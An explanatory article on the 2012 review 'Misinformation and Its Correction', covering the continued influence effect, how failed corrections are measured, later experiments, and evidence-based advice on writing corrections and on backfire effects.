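# Misinformation and Its Correction: the 2012 review by Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues

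## What the review found and how a failed correction is measured

People often keep reasoning from a false report after they have read, understood and remembered its correction. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. *Misinformation and Its Correction*, published in *Psychological Science in the Public Interest* in December 2012, reviews experiments on the effect and draws practical advice from them. The five authors were Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker of the University of Western Australia, Colleen Seifert and Norbert Schwarz of the University of Michigan, and John Cook of both Western Australia and the University of Queensland. The review is meant for psychologists and for people who have to issue corrections, such as journalists, health professionals, educators and science communicators.

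The review has become a standard reference, with 2,333 Scopus citations listed in the University of Western Australia's research repository. Later experimenters cite it mainly to show that corrections fall short. For example, the 2025 paper *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time* lists it among the reviews that document the effect. They also cite it for its list of rival explanations and for its claim that repeating a myth strengthens it, which has held up less well in later research.

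Lewandowsky and colleagues define misinformation more narrowly than everyday usage does, as information that people first take to be valid and that someone later retracts or corrects. The definition applies regardless of intent, so it includes both an early death toll from the 2011 tsunami in Japan that a better count later replaced and a deliberate lie that someone later exposed. It excludes eyewitness studies in which researchers give people misleading details after an event and then test their memory of it. It also excludes ignorance, which Lewandowsky and colleagues suspect is less harmful than misinformation. People who know that they lack knowledge fall back on rules of thumb and hold their conclusions loosely, while people with false beliefs often hold them with conviction.

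The review first traces misinformation to rumours and fiction, governments and politicians, vested interests, and the media, including the internet. It then describes how people judge whether a claim is true. They consider whether it fits what they already believe, forms a coherent story, comes from a credible source and is believed by others, and they often decide by how familiar it feels.

### The warehouse fire

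Much of the evidence comes from one kind of experiment, which Wilkes and Leatherbarrow devised in 1988 and Johnson and Seifert developed in 1994. Connor Desai and Reimers (2018), in *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, reused Johnson and Seifert's materials online and described them in detail. Participants read a news report about a fire at a stationery warehouse in 15 short messages, which appear one at a time, and they cannot go back. Message 6 contains the misinformation that a closet had held carelessly stored cans of oil paint and gas cylinders. Message 13 retracts this by saying that the closet was actually empty. Participants in an uncorrected group instead read that the injured firefighters have left hospital.

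Readers then answer questions about the report. Some are inference questions, such as "What caused the black smoke?", which do not mention paint or gas but can be answered by referring to them. Others test memory for plain facts, such as what business the firm was in, to check that the groups took in the report equally well. The last two are about the content of message 13 and show which readers remember the retraction.

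Researchers count the answers that rely on the misinformation. In Connor Desai and Reimers's version, an answer scores 1 if it states or strongly implies that the paint and gas caused or contributed to the fire, and 0 otherwise. For example, "Fire spread quickly due to gas cylinder explosion" scores 1. An answer that gives "a lot of flammable things in the shop" as the cause scores 0 because it does not specifically mention gas, paint, liquids or the closet. With six inference questions, the total ranges from 0 to 6.

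Lewandowsky and colleagues report that in such experiments a retraction at most halves the number of references to the misinformation, even among people who acknowledge the retraction and demonstrably remember it. In some experiments, including Johnson and Seifert's, a retraction made no detectable difference. The figure of one half comes from two 2011 papers by Ecker, Lewandowsky and co-workers, so it is better read as a rough ceiling for stories of this type than as a constant. Results also vary from one run to the next. When participants typed their answers, Connor Desai and Reimers found that the retraction clearly reduced references in an experiment with 78 people but not in another with 157. They suspect that the true reduction on this story is small and that the usual samples are too small to detect it reliably.

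The review found that people can remember a correction and still rely on the falsehood. Anyone checking on their own correction therefore can't tell whether it worked from a survey that asks only whether people saw it or can repeat it.

### Why it takes three groups

A count of references means little by itself. Some people might guess that a warehouse fire involved gas cylinders without ever having read so. To judge a correction one therefore needs the scores of people who never received the misinformation (the baseline), of people who received it without a correction, and of people who received both. The share of the misinformation's effect that survives is then:

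remaining influence = (corrected score − baseline) ÷ (uncorrected score − baseline)

Take some invented numbers. People who never read about the paint and gas make 1 reference on average, uncorrected readers make 5 and corrected readers make 2. Remaining influence is (2 − 1) ÷ (5 − 1), or 25%. Without the baseline, the same correction looks worse, because 2 references out of 5 suggest that 40% is left. Without the uncorrected group, all one can say is that corrected readers mention the paint twice as often as people who never heard of it, which sounds like failure although the correction removed three quarters of the effect. (The review's "at most half" is a statement about raw counts, so it matches a remaining influence of 50% only if the baseline is zero.)

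A result of 0 means that the correction brought people back to the baseline, and 1 means that it had no effect. A result above 1 is a backfire effect. The ratio is useless when the misinformation barely affected the uncorrected group, because the divisor is then close to zero and a small sampling error can change the result greatly.

Published experiments often lack one of the groups. In *I know It’s false*, Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023) repeated Johnson and Seifert's experiment with 44 French speakers. Of these, 21 read about the paint and gas and then the retraction, while 23 read from the start that the closet was empty. The misinformed readers relied more on the paint and gas in their inferences, so some of the misinformation's effect had survived the retraction. There was no uncorrected group, so the share of the original effect that survived is unknown.

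The baseline is also easy to get wrong. In their second pair of experiments, Connor Desai and Reimers included people who read only the retraction, reworded to say that a closet "reportedly containing" paint and gas had been empty. These people referred to the paint and gas about as often as those who had read the misinformation first. Connor Desai and Reimers concluded that readers may search their memory for a possible cause and recall the paint but not the context in which they read about it. Laurent and colleagues object that the retraction could have worked completely and still produced this result if people tend to mention paint and gas anyway. The experiments cannot settle the point because everyone in them had read about paint and gas in some form, so even the people who read only the retraction cannot serve as a baseline.

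Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Did he or didn’t he?*, had all three groups, with about 100 people in each, and ran the comparison three times. Their misinformation concerned a person instead of an event. Participants read 27 statements about a man called John, nearly all of them dull, but one said that he had done something nasty. For the corrected group a flat denial followed six statements later. The baseline group read a harmless statement in place of the nasty one. Everyone then answered inference questions, scored from 0 to 7, and rated how likeable John was. Dividing the differences that Mickelberg and colleagues report gives these values:

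| What John supposedly did | Uncorrected inference score minus baseline | Corrected inference score minus baseline | Remaining influence on inferences | Remaining influence on likeability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had an affair with his best friend's wife | 3.69 | 0.23 | 6% | 20% |
| Kicked his dog hard in the head | 4.22 | 0.49 | 12% | 21% |
| Cut down his neighbours' tree | 3.74 | 0.02 | under 1% | none |

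All of these fractions are far below half. Mickelberg and colleagues count a continued influence effect in only one of the three experiments, the one about the dog, because the corrected group's difference from the baseline was larger than chance would explain only in that experiment. But on likeability, a fifth of the original effect remained after correction for both the affair and the dog. The dog story had initially lowered likeability about twice as much, so the remaining fifth was large enough to detect. "No continued influence" in an experiment of this size can therefore mean that a small effect remained but went undetected, and Mickelberg and colleagues could not rule this out for the affair or the tree in their follow-up tests.

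### Listerine

The groups are harder to find outside the laboratory. The review's main case is Listerine, an American mouthwash whose advertisements had claimed for more than 50 years that it helped prevent colds and sore throats or made them milder. After a long legal battle, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the company to withdraw the claim in its own advertising. For 16 months between 1978 and 1980, the company ran 30-second television spots with a 5-second disclosure in the middle, on a budget of $10 million.

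Armstrong, Gural and Russ surveyed national samples by telephone at several points in the campaign. According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, belief that Listerine relieved colds fell significantly but stayed high. Among Listerine users, 42% still thought the company promoted it as an effective cold remedy, and 57% said its supposed medicinal effects were a key reason they bought it, compared with 15% of users of a competing product.

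Those figures can't show how much the false claim still influenced people after the correction. The earlier surveys can stand in for an uncorrected group, but after half a century of advertising, there were hardly any American adults who had never heard the claim and could serve as a baseline. Users of the rival brand are a poor substitute because people who wanted a cold remedy would have been more likely to choose Listerine. The 42% also refers to what people thought the advertisements claimed, not whether they thought the mouthwash worked. And a 5-second disclosure can fail because viewers don't take it in. Lewandowsky and colleagues separate this practical problem of reaching people from the psychological problem of correcting what they believe, but the campaign's results combine the two. So although the campaign is only weak evidence about why corrections fail, it is good evidence that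 many people can keep acting on a false claim after an expensive correction.

### Why a retraction falls short

Lewandowsky and colleagues give four explanations for why people keep relying on misinformation after a correction, and all four can be true at once. Later work most strongly supports a gap in the reader's mental model, with some support for failed retrieval from memory. Support for familiarity as an explanation has weakened, and few studies have tested resistance to being told what to think.

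The gap explanation assumes that readers build a model of an event as the report unfolds. In the warehouse story, negligence put flammable goods in the closet, an electrical fault set them alight, and the warehouse burned. Once the retraction removes the flammable goods, the fire no longer makes sense. Many people seem to prefer a complete but wrong story to a correct but incomplete one, so when asked for a cause they cite the gas cylinders. This would explain why a correction works better when it supplies an alternative explanation.

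Mickelberg and colleagues think it may also explain why John's reputation recovered so well. A fire must have a cause, but a person's behaviour can be read in many ways, so retracting a claim about a person leaves less unexplained. They proposed this after the fact, and their materials test it only loosely. Each experiment included a detail that fitted the accusation. In one story, readers learned that a vet had treated John's dog for a head injury, and the accusation kept some influence after the retraction. But the neighbours' missing tree needed explaining just as much as the dog's injury, and in that story the retraction worked almost perfectly.

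*The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026) reports a more direct test. Its 435 participants read that a waterworks had shut down because a company dumped toxic chemicals, and later read a retraction of the accusation. After each statement, the researchers measured how far participants' understanding of the situation, or situation model, depended on the accusation. They also varied whether each statement came from a credible journalist or a dubious blogger, and whether participants learned this before or after reading it. The source's credibility changed final judgements only when participants knew it beforehand, in time for it to shape their situation model. The model they held after the retraction accounted for all of the effect of the accuser's credibility and part of the effect of the retractor's. If corrections failed only because of what happens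 when people search their memory for an answer, learning about the source afterwards should have mattered too. Model-updating alone could not explain some unexpected results.

The failed-retrieval explanation has several versions. A reader may remember the paint and gas but wrongly place them in the final police report. Or the paint may come to mind automatically, and the reader does not make the effort to check whether it was retracted. In a third version, memory stores a retraction as the original statement plus a "negation tag" ("there were oil paints and gas cylinders—NOT"), and the tag can be lost, particularly in old age or when people are thinking about other things. The review supports this version with an experiment on descriptions of people. Readers rarely misremembered "not messy" as "messy", presumably because they had stored it as "tidy". But "charismatic" has no such ready opposite,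 and more of them recalled "not charismatic" as "charismatic". John's case is some evidence against the tag, because the retractions about him mostly worked even though they were bare negations ("John did NOT have an affair"), which a lost tag should harm most.

Other evidence leaves failed retrieval as a possible explanation. Sanderson, Farrell and Ecker (2022), in *Examining the role of information integration in the continued influence effect*, describe two brain-imaging studies with conflicting results, one suggesting a failure while people take in the retraction and the other a failure while they recall it. In their own experiments, some participants changed rooms between the misinformation and the retraction, which should have made the two harder to connect. Moving between real rooms made no difference. Moving between virtual rooms reduced reliance on the misinformation, the opposite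 of what the gap explanation predicts, perhaps because the retraction then stood out better in memory.

According to the familiarity explanation, people tend to believe claims that come to mind easily, and a retraction that has to mention paint and gas makes them come to mind more easily. Wong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, tested this while tracking the eye movements of 74 students. The students read pairs of short news articles in which the second article sometimes corrected the cause given in the first, for example by changing arson to lightning. Half of these corrections also reminded readers of the original claim. On a scale from 0 to 1, reliance on the misinformation averaged 0.70 without a correction, 0.55 with one and 0.49 with a correction that repeated the claim. Readers who had seen the reminder were also more likely to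 recall that the story had changed (53% against 32%). These results go against the familiarity explanation, but the students answered the questions soon after reading, and familiarity should mislead people most once they have forgotten the details.

The eye-movement data also showed that readers spent longer on articles that contained a correction, even allowing for length, and less time on the surrounding details, so they were not skimming past the corrections. Wong and colleagues also found that working memory, the capacity to hold and handle information in mind, did not predict who kept relying on the misinformation. They take this as evidence against the view that people fail to integrate the correction, but the evidence is weak because their two working-memory tests were unreliable (split-half reliabilities of .31 and .35). The study also had no group that never read the misinformation,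 so the 0.49 does not measure how much influence was left. For example, one question asked whether the government should spend more on preventing arson, and plenty of people would agree with that without having read about a fire.

The remaining explanation is reactance, the dislike of being told what to think or do. The review cites mock-trial studies from 1977 and 1995 in which a judge ruled a piece of evidence inadmissible. Jurors convicted more often when the judge explained the ruling at length than when the judge gave no reasons. None of the later experiments above varied how commanding a correction sounded, so support for reactance still comes largely from those mock trials.

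## How to write a correction

According to Lewandowsky and colleagues, psychologists knew three ways to make a retraction work better by 2012: warning people when they first encounter the misinformation, telling them what happened instead, and repeating the retraction. Wording the retraction more clearly had not helped, and neither had placing it straight after the falsehood. Lewandowsky and colleagues also suggest drawing attention to the motives of whoever spread the falsehood, though the main tests of this technique came after their review.

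### Warn readers

Much of the evidence on warnings and alternative explanations comes from two experiments that Ecker and colleagues published in 2010. In the first, 125 psychology students read 14 messages about a minibus accident. According to the fourth message, the passengers were elderly people returning to a nursing home. For four of the five groups, the eleventh message retracted this.

Before the story, one of those groups read a general warning that the media sometimes fail to check facts before publishing. Another read a specific warning that people keep relying on information after it has been corrected, with two examples, the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction and jurors' use of inadmissible evidence. A third group read no warning, but its retraction came with an alternative explanation, that the passengers were college hockey players coming home from a victory party.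 The second experiment combined the specific warning with the alternative explanation.

| What readers received | Mean references to old age | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|
| No retraction | 5.06 | 100% |
| Retraction only | 4.04 | 80% |
| General warning, then retraction | 3.36 | 66% |
| Specific warning, then retraction | 2.12 | 42% |
| Retraction with alternative | 2.22 | 44% |
| Specific warning, then retraction with alternative (second experiment) | 1.04 | 22% |

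The percentages assume a baseline of zero, because readers in the second experiment who learned from the start that the passengers were hockey players never mentioned old age. The story emphasizes how helpless the passengers were, so the true baseline may be higher, which would make the percentages lower. The last row uses the second experiment's own uncorrected score, 4.64.

The specific warning worked about as well as the alternative, but it also told readers to answer the questions without relying on outdated information, so some of them may have been following instructions. The general warning did not do significantly better than a retraction alone, except among readers who remembered the retraction. Even so, *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a guide for practitioners by Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2020), recommends general warnings and gives nearly the same sentence as an example.

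Lewandowsky and colleagues also advise warning people before they see the misinformation. The 2010 experiments can't confirm that this timing is better, because every warning in them came before the misinformation. To support the timing, they also cite earlier work, including a 1993 study in which Schul found that people spent longer on misinformation after a warning. They suggest that people normally expect what they read to be true, and that a warning changes this expectation early enough for people to mark the claim as suspect.

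Someone writing a correction has usually missed the chance to warn people before they meet the falsehood. Buczel, Szyszka and colleagues (2022), in *Vaccination against misinformation*, consider it rather unrealistic to give such warnings about specific falsehoods. They tested inoculation, which warns people that someone may try to change their minds and rebuts the arguments they may hear. Inoculated participants relied less on the misinformation when the retraction came from a trustworthy, expert source, while the source made no difference to participants who hadn't been inoculated.

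It may not matter much if a correction comes after the misinformation. In *A Comparison of Prebunking and Debunking Interventions for Implied versus Explicit Misinformation*, Tay and co-workers used invented claims about fair trade and found that a rebuttal worked better after the misinformation than before it, though both helped.

The review's closing list of recommendations puts the warning in yet another place, inside the correction and just before the myth is mentioned. The 2010 experiments did not test a warning there, so the figures in the table don't show how well it would work. But a warning takes only a few words, so a writer loses little by including one.

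### Supply an alternative explanation

A retraction leaves a gap in readers' mental model of the event, which an alternative explanation can fill. Lewandowsky and colleagues say this explanation must be plausible and must account for whatever the misinformation had explained. Ideally, it also explains why people believed the misinformation.

Lewandowsky, Ecker and colleagues give the example of a site in Iraq that early reports had described as holding weapons of mass destruction. A correction could state that the building was a grain silo, but readers would still wonder why anyone took it for a weapons site. A chemical factory is a better alternative because it may contain some of the same components as such weapons, which makes the mistake understandable. They offer this comparison as an illustration and report no experiment on it.

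The alternative explanation also has to be simple, since people may reject a complicated account in favour of a simpler one that keeps the misinformation. The writer has to supply the alternative, because Johnson and Seifert found that asking readers to think of other causes themselves did not reduce their reliance on the false one.

The review's claim that an alternative can eliminate the continued influence effect is too strong. It rests partly on Johnson and Seifert's 1994 experiments. There, the effect disappeared from answers to the inference questions, but not from a broader count that included answers to the memory questions. In the minibus experiment, the alternative removed a little under half of the references that a bare retraction left. Even with the specific warning added, 17 of 42 readers mentioned old age at least once. Buczel and colleagues also cite experiments in which an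 alternative did not work at all.

The evidence for explaining how the error arose is weaker. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, presented the warehouse fire story to 365 Americans as a series of tweets. One group read no correction, and another read a plain one. A third read a correction that also attributed the falsehood to a lie, and a fourth read one that attributed it to an honest mistake. Uncorrected readers referred to the paint and gas about three times as often as readers of any of the corrections, and neither explanation made the correction detectably more effective. A second experiment, with 158 people and an additional story about a van crash, gave the same result.

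These experiments don't rule out a modest benefit from explaining why someone made a false statement. In the larger one, the estimate for the honest-mistake explanation ranges from 44% fewer references than a plain correction to 32% more. The experiments tested only this kind of explanation. None of the corrections gave the real cause of the fire, so the results aren't evidence against alternative explanations.

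Connor Desai and Reimers suggest that a physical explanation might work better than a story about a lie or misunderstanding. A 1994 experiment by Bush, Johnson and Seifert came closer to giving a physical explanation, with a correction that said the closet had held coffee and soda cans, not paint and gas cylinders. Corrections that explained the error had only a marginal advantage over those that did not. So a writer who knows how the mistake happened should include the explanation if it is short, but not expect it to help much.

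The choice of story mattered far more. In the second experiment, a plain correction cut references to the misinformation to about a third in the fire story, but to about a nineteenth in the van crash story, where the misinformation had blamed a drunk driver. Connor Desai and Reimers had closely matched the two stories in structure and length and could not explain the difference. The same wording may therefore work well on one topic and much worse on another.

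### Repeat the retraction if the falsehood was repeated

In *Correcting false information in memory*, Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2011) separately varied how strongly readers took in the misinformation and the retraction. When readers had read the misinformation several times, repeating the retraction reduced the misinformation's influence but did not eliminate it. When they had read it only once, three retractions reduced its influence no more than one did.

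One possible reason, Lewandowsky and colleagues suggest, is that people store a separate memory each time they read a falsehood, and one retraction is enough to mark one memory as false. Further retractions then help only if unmarked memories remain. The researchers also mention evidence that insisting too much can make readers doubt a correction. Whatever the reason, repeating the misinformation had a stronger and more reliable effect than repeating the retraction.

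The review's short list of advice recommends repeated retractions without this condition. A newspaper that printed an error once probably gains little by retracting it three times in the same article. A health agency has more reason to repeat its correction of a rumour that people hear every week. According to the handbook, even detailed corrections also wear off over time, so people may need to hear them again. A test given shortly after reading can't detect this fading.

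### Discredit the source where that is fair

Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, tested whether attacking the credibility of a source of misinformation helps. In their first experiment, 292 Americans each read five invented news articles. In one, a health researcher claimed that a blood-pressure drug called Cendexyl also treats menopause symptoms. Depending on the version, a gynaecologist then replied that this was false, that the researcher had not disclosed funding from the drug's maker, or both. Some versions had no reply, and a baseline version left out the claim.

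Participants rated statements such as "Cendexyl treatments should be covered by health insurance for menopausal symptoms" from 0 to 10. The second experiment, with 564 people, omitted the corrections and compared two ways to discredit a source, by pointing to a conflict of interest or to a history of false claims. The source was a person for half of the participants and a media outlet for the other half. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported means.

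| Source of the falsehood | Response to it | Baseline | No response | After response | Remaining influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person (experiment 1) | Conflict of interest | 4.11 | 6.87 | 5.17 | 38% |
| Person (experiment 1) | Correction | 4.11 | 6.87 | 4.62 | 18% |
| Person (experiment 1) | Both | 4.11 | 6.87 | 4.17 | 2% |
| Person (experiment 2) | Conflict of interest | 3.90 | 6.63 | 5.09 | 44% |
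| Person (experiment 2) | Past false claims | 3.90 | 6.63 | 4.71 | 30% |
| Media outlet (experiment 2) | Conflict of interest | 4.28 | 6.71 | 5.18 | 37% |
| Media outlet (experiment 2) | Past false claims | 4.28 | 6.71 | 5.30 | 42% |

Discrediting the source removed more than half of the misinformation's effect in every case. The plain correction did better, and the two together brought readers back to the baseline, as far as the experiment could detect. But every response in the first experiment also told readers to disregard the original claim, so even the version that only attacked the source included something close to a retraction. Ecker and colleagues also note that people tend to avoid the ends of a rating scale, which may have made the combined version seem to remove more of the misinformation's effect than it did.

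The researchers expected a conflict of interest to do more damage than a poor record because it bears directly on the claim. For people, a poor record did more damage, and for media outlets there was no clear difference.

Other findings are mixed. Barnes and co-workers, whom Ecker and colleagues cite, found that attacking a scientist's honesty reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as attacking the claims did, while attacking the scientist's competence had no effect. In a study by Wood and co-workers, discrediting anti-vaccine campaigners did not reduce false beliefs about vaccines. In the 2022 experiments on the warehouse fire, a correction that blamed the falsehood on a lie worked no better than a plain correction. Those experiments were less sensitive than the 2024 ones because each person read only one version, whereas in 2024 each person read all of them. The benefit of adding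 an attack on the source to a correction was also small in 2024, at 0.45 points on the 10-point scale.

Discrediting a source also lowers belief in its new claims. In the second experiment, participants' belief in a person's new claims averaged 5.86 when nobody had discredited that person and 4.10 after mention of past false claims. This helps readers if the source is unreliable, but if it made one honest mistake, they may doubt true things it tells them later. Writers should therefore use the technique only when they can document a conflict of interest or a record of false claims.

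The 2% in the table is a best case, because in all the 2024 experiments the reply followed the falsehood immediately, as it might in a conversation or an article that quotes both sides. Corrections from newspapers and public agencies usually come later. Ecker and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier experiments, in which Walter and Tukachinsky found signs that misinformation keeps more of its influence when the correction is delayed.

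### The handbook format

Four of the review's five authors were among the 22 who wrote *The Debunking Handbook 2020*. According to the University of Bristol, all of them agreed on every point in it. Their agreement makes it a good guide to expert opinion in 2020, though it is not a test of the format. The handbook arranges a correction in four parts:

1. **Fact.** Open with what is true, in a few plain words, and give it as much prominence as the falsehood had. If the truth is too complicated for that, start with why the myth is wrong.
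2. **Myth.** Warn that a false claim is coming, then state it once.
3. **Fallacy.** Explain why people believed the claim, how it is now clear that it is wrong, and why the alternative is right. If the claim depends on a faulty argument, name the fault, because readers may then recognise it on other topics.
4. **Fact.** End with the truth again, so that it is the last thing people read.

In this invented case, a local news site reported that dye leaking from a factory had turned a town's tap water brown, and the water company then found the real cause. The right-hand column divides a bare retraction among the same four parts.

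| Part | Full correction | Bare retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Rust turned Millbrook's tap water brown on Tuesday. The water company was flushing its mains, and the fast flow loosened rust inside old iron pipes. | |
| Myth | A false report blamed dye from the Orchard Road factory. | On Tuesday we reported that dye from the Orchard Road factory had turned Millbrook's tap water brown. |
| Fallacy | Neighbours had seen brown water running past the factory gate and took it for a spill. It came from a hydrant that the water company had opened there. Samples from nine homes contained iron but no dye. | This was incorrect. |
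| Fact | The brown colour was rust from the pipes. | |

The bare retraction gives readers no cause for the brown water except the dye they have just read about. In the full version, rust explains everything the dye had explained, and the open hydrant explains why people suspected the factory. "Routine maintenance" would have had the same flaw as the grain silo. It would have been true, but it would not have explained why the water turned brown.

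The full version doesn't attack the neighbours or the news site, because both made an honest mistake. If the story had come from a competitor of the factory, the correction could fairly have mentioned that.

Sometimes nobody knows the real cause yet. If the water company had only the nine samples, the writer could not open with rust and would have to start with the evidence against dye: "Tests of tap water from nine Millbrook homes found no dye." The writer could then add that the cause was still unknown and that the company was investigating. Such a correction leaves the gap open but is still worth publishing. The gynaecologist's reply in the 2024 experiment offered no alternative treatment or other explanation, but it removed about four fifths of the misinformation's effect.

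## Whether a correction can strengthen a false belief

Writers who follow the handbook's format state the myth and then explain at some length why it is wrong. In 2012 Lewandowsky and colleagues thought either step could leave people believing the myth more firmly than if nobody had corrected it. They called this a backfire effect and warned of three kinds. Repeating a myth might make it more familiar, rebutting it with too many arguments might be overkill, and challenging people's worldview might make them defend it. Later experiments, several by the same researchers, have found little sign of any of the three.

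### Familiarity

Familiar claims tend to seem true, and familiarity lasts longer than memory for the details of a correction. A reader may later recognise the myth but not remember what was wrong with it.

The review's main evidence was a study of a handout from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that listed myths about flu vaccination beside facts. According to a 2007 chapter by Schwarz and co-workers, people could tell the myths from the facts just after reading it. The review reports that thirty minutes later they mistook more myths for facts than people who had never seen the handout did, and fewer of them intended to get vaccinated.

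The first of those comparisons may not exist. Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky (2017), in *The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information*, point out that the result comes from an unpublished manuscript. After 30 minutes, readers took 15% of the myths for facts and only 2% of the facts for myths, but no corresponding figure is available for people without a handout, who might have believed more than 15% of the myths. Readers did have a less favourable attitude to the vaccine than people without a handout, but this could have been a worldview reaction, since vaccination is contentious.

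Cameron and co-workers tested the same handout in 2013, measuring people's knowledge before they read it and again a week later. According to *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020), every format reduced misconceptions. The list of myths and facts did best, and a version that avoided the myths did worst.

Swire and colleagues looked for the effect where it should have been strongest, in older people and after long delays. They asked 93 students and 109 people over 50 to rate their belief in 20 myths and 20 facts from 0 to 10. Participants then read whether each statement was true or false, either alone or with three or four sentences of explanation. Belief in the myths started at about 6, fell after the correction and then gradually rose again. On average it stayed below its starting level, even among the older participants after three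 weeks. Among the students, only one myth was rated higher a week after its correction than before, and the rise was small (from 5.04 to 5.33).

In another 2017 experiment, Ecker, Hogan and Lewandowsky found that corrections reduced the influence of misinformation more when they repeated it than when they avoided it. They suggest that readers need to have the false and the true version in mind at the same time to notice the conflict.

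The remaining question was whether a correction could strengthen belief in a myth among people who first hear of it from the correction. Ecker and colleagues tested this in three online experiments with 1,718 people. They chose claims that hardly anyone had heard before and marked each false one only with the word "FALSE" and a red cross. A week later, participants answered inference questions scored from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared their scores with those of people who had seen neither the claims nor the corrections.

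| Experiment | Saw nothing | Saw only the correction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.06 | 5.40 | +0.34 |
| 2 | 5.01 | 4.99 | −0.02 |
| 3, with an easy memory task while reading | 5.11 | 4.74 | −0.37 |
| 3, with a hard memory task while reading | 5.11 | 5.08 | −0.03 |

The first experiment produced a small but statistically significant backfire effect, which on its own would have seemed to support the 2012 warning. But the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the procedure with more people, and in the third experiment the correction helped unless readers were busy with a hard task. The combined inference scores were about nine times more likely if there was no backfire effect than if there was one.

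A writer can therefore state the myth, even to people who may not have heard it. Ecker and colleagues still advise against repeating it needlessly, because one mention makes clear what the correction is about and further mentions only make the myth more familiar.

### Fading

A correction that wears off can look like one that backfires, because in both cases belief in the myth rises after the correction. Comparison with people who received no correction distinguishes the two. As a correction wears off, the myth's remaining influence rises towards its level in the uncorrected group (100%), whereas in a backfire effect it exceeds that level.

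The second of the three experiments shows that a rise in scores after a correction need not mean the correction has largely failed. People who read the false claims and then the corrections scored 3.49 on the inference questions straight afterwards and 4.98 a week later. They were still no more misinformed than people who had never seen the claims, who scored 5.01, while people who had seen the claims uncorrected scored 5.51 after a week. The corrected readers had lost only the extra doubt that initially pushed their scores below the baseline.

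Corrections do still fade, which is a problem. In experiments by Swire and colleagues, people's belief in myths recovered over the week after they read that the myths were false, while their belief in facts held steady after they read that the facts were true. Detailed explanations had a more lasting effect than simply labelling a claim true or false, except among people aged 65 and over, for whom the detail made no clear difference. Like the handbook, Swire and colleagues recommend repeating important corrections, even though this also repeats the myth.

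### Overkill

The review's summary chart advises writers to use fewer arguments, on the grounds that "less is more" and a simple myth is more attractive than a complicated rebuttal. In much of the research behind this advice, however, people had to come up with the counterarguments themselves. Someone who struggles to think of a tenth reason to doubt a belief may conclude that there is little to be said against it. Readers of a correction don't have this difficulty, because the reasons are given to them.

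The review also cited contrary evidence from Kowalski and Taylor, who compared two ways of teaching psychology. Lectures that directly refuted common misconceptions worked better than lectures that gave the same information without refuting them. Lewandowsky and colleagues concluded that careful, prolonged dissection of false arguments might help people learn, which is hard to reconcile with their advice to be brief.

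*Refutations of equivocal claims* (2019), by Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues, tested whether the number of counterarguments matters. In three experiments, four to six relevant counterarguments reduced belief at least as much as two did, while irrelevant ones had no effect. The advantage of detailed explanations in the 2017 experiments fits this result. A more recent review, *Changing beliefs or changing behavior?*, lists detailed refutation among the best-supported ways of fighting false beliefs.

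So writers have no reason to drop a good argument for fear of including too many. It may help to put the best one first, since newspaper readers, unlike people in experiments, often don't read to the end.

### Worldview

People who meet evidence against a belief that matters to them may argue with it in their heads. If they come up with enough objections, they could end up more convinced of the belief. The review describes interviews in which researchers confronted people with such evidence and asked them to respond aloud. Some produced counterarguments, and others just refused to change their minds. A person can respond in either way without believing the myth more strongly, so neither response is in itself a backfire effect.

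Nyhan and Reifler reported the best-known example in 2010. Their participants read mock news articles containing a misleading political claim, and some versions included a correction. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had. A correction of the claim that President Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue also backfired among conservatives. But in a second experiment by Nyhan and Reifler, the Iraq correction did not backfire among conservatives as a whole.

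Other evidence in the review was mixed. Hart and Nisbet found that messages about the health effects of climate change reduced Republicans' support for climate policy, although support for a policy is not a factual belief. In an experiment by Ecker and co-workers, people read about a robbery with an Indigenous Australian suspect. More prejudiced readers referred to the suspect's race more often, but a retraction worked as well for them as for unprejudiced readers. The pattern was the same for readers' hostility to Islam when a story first blamed a plane crash on terrorism.

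Lewandowsky and colleagues suggested that worldview interferes only with corrections about real events, on which people already have opinions. Wood and Porter tested this in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), with more than 10,000 people and 52 issues, many of them politically divisive. Corrections generally moved people towards the facts, even when the facts contradicted their politics.

Nyhan has since reached a similar view, writing in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (2021) that later research and media coverage exaggerated how general and important the 2010 finding was. Corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate. In Nyhan's account, political myths survive partly because the benefit of a correction fades while politicians and media keep repeating the myth.

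Worldview still affects how many people believe a myth in the first place. If 60% of one party and 20% of another believe something false, and a correction lowers both figures by 10 points, the gap between the parties is still 40 points. The correction has not backfired, because belief fell in both parties.

#### Affirming values and changing behaviour

When an audience is likely to resist a correction, the review suggests presenting the facts in terms that suit the audience's values. In one study it cites, Republicans accepted a charge far more readily when it was called a "carbon offset" than when it was called a "tax". The review also suggests self-affirmation, in which people first write a few sentences about a time they acted on a value important to them.

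Some of this advice has weak support. The review proposed presenting action on climate change as a business opportunity, citing work that presented environmental protection as a way to preserve the existing social order. A later replication, *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment*, only weakly supported that work's findings. It also found signs that left-wing participants became less willing to act, so a message that suits one audience's values may put off another.

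The review's other proposal was to leave the belief alone and change behaviour through "nudges", which steer people's choices without restricting them. Only 15–20% of people register as organ donors where they have to opt in, but over 90% are donors where they have to opt out. Tax credits might persuade people to drive low-emission cars whatever they believe about the climate. Nudges can be worthwhile in themselves, but each changes one kind of behaviour, and people may still rely on the false belief when they vote or advise their friends. The risk of backfire is no longer a good reason to choose a nudge over a correction.

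### How an experiment can produce a false backfire

Many of the studies that reported backfire effects measured belief with a single question. In *Searching for the Backfire Effect*, Swire-Thompson, DeGutis and Lazer (2020) identify this as a likely source of error, because people do not always answer the same question the same way.

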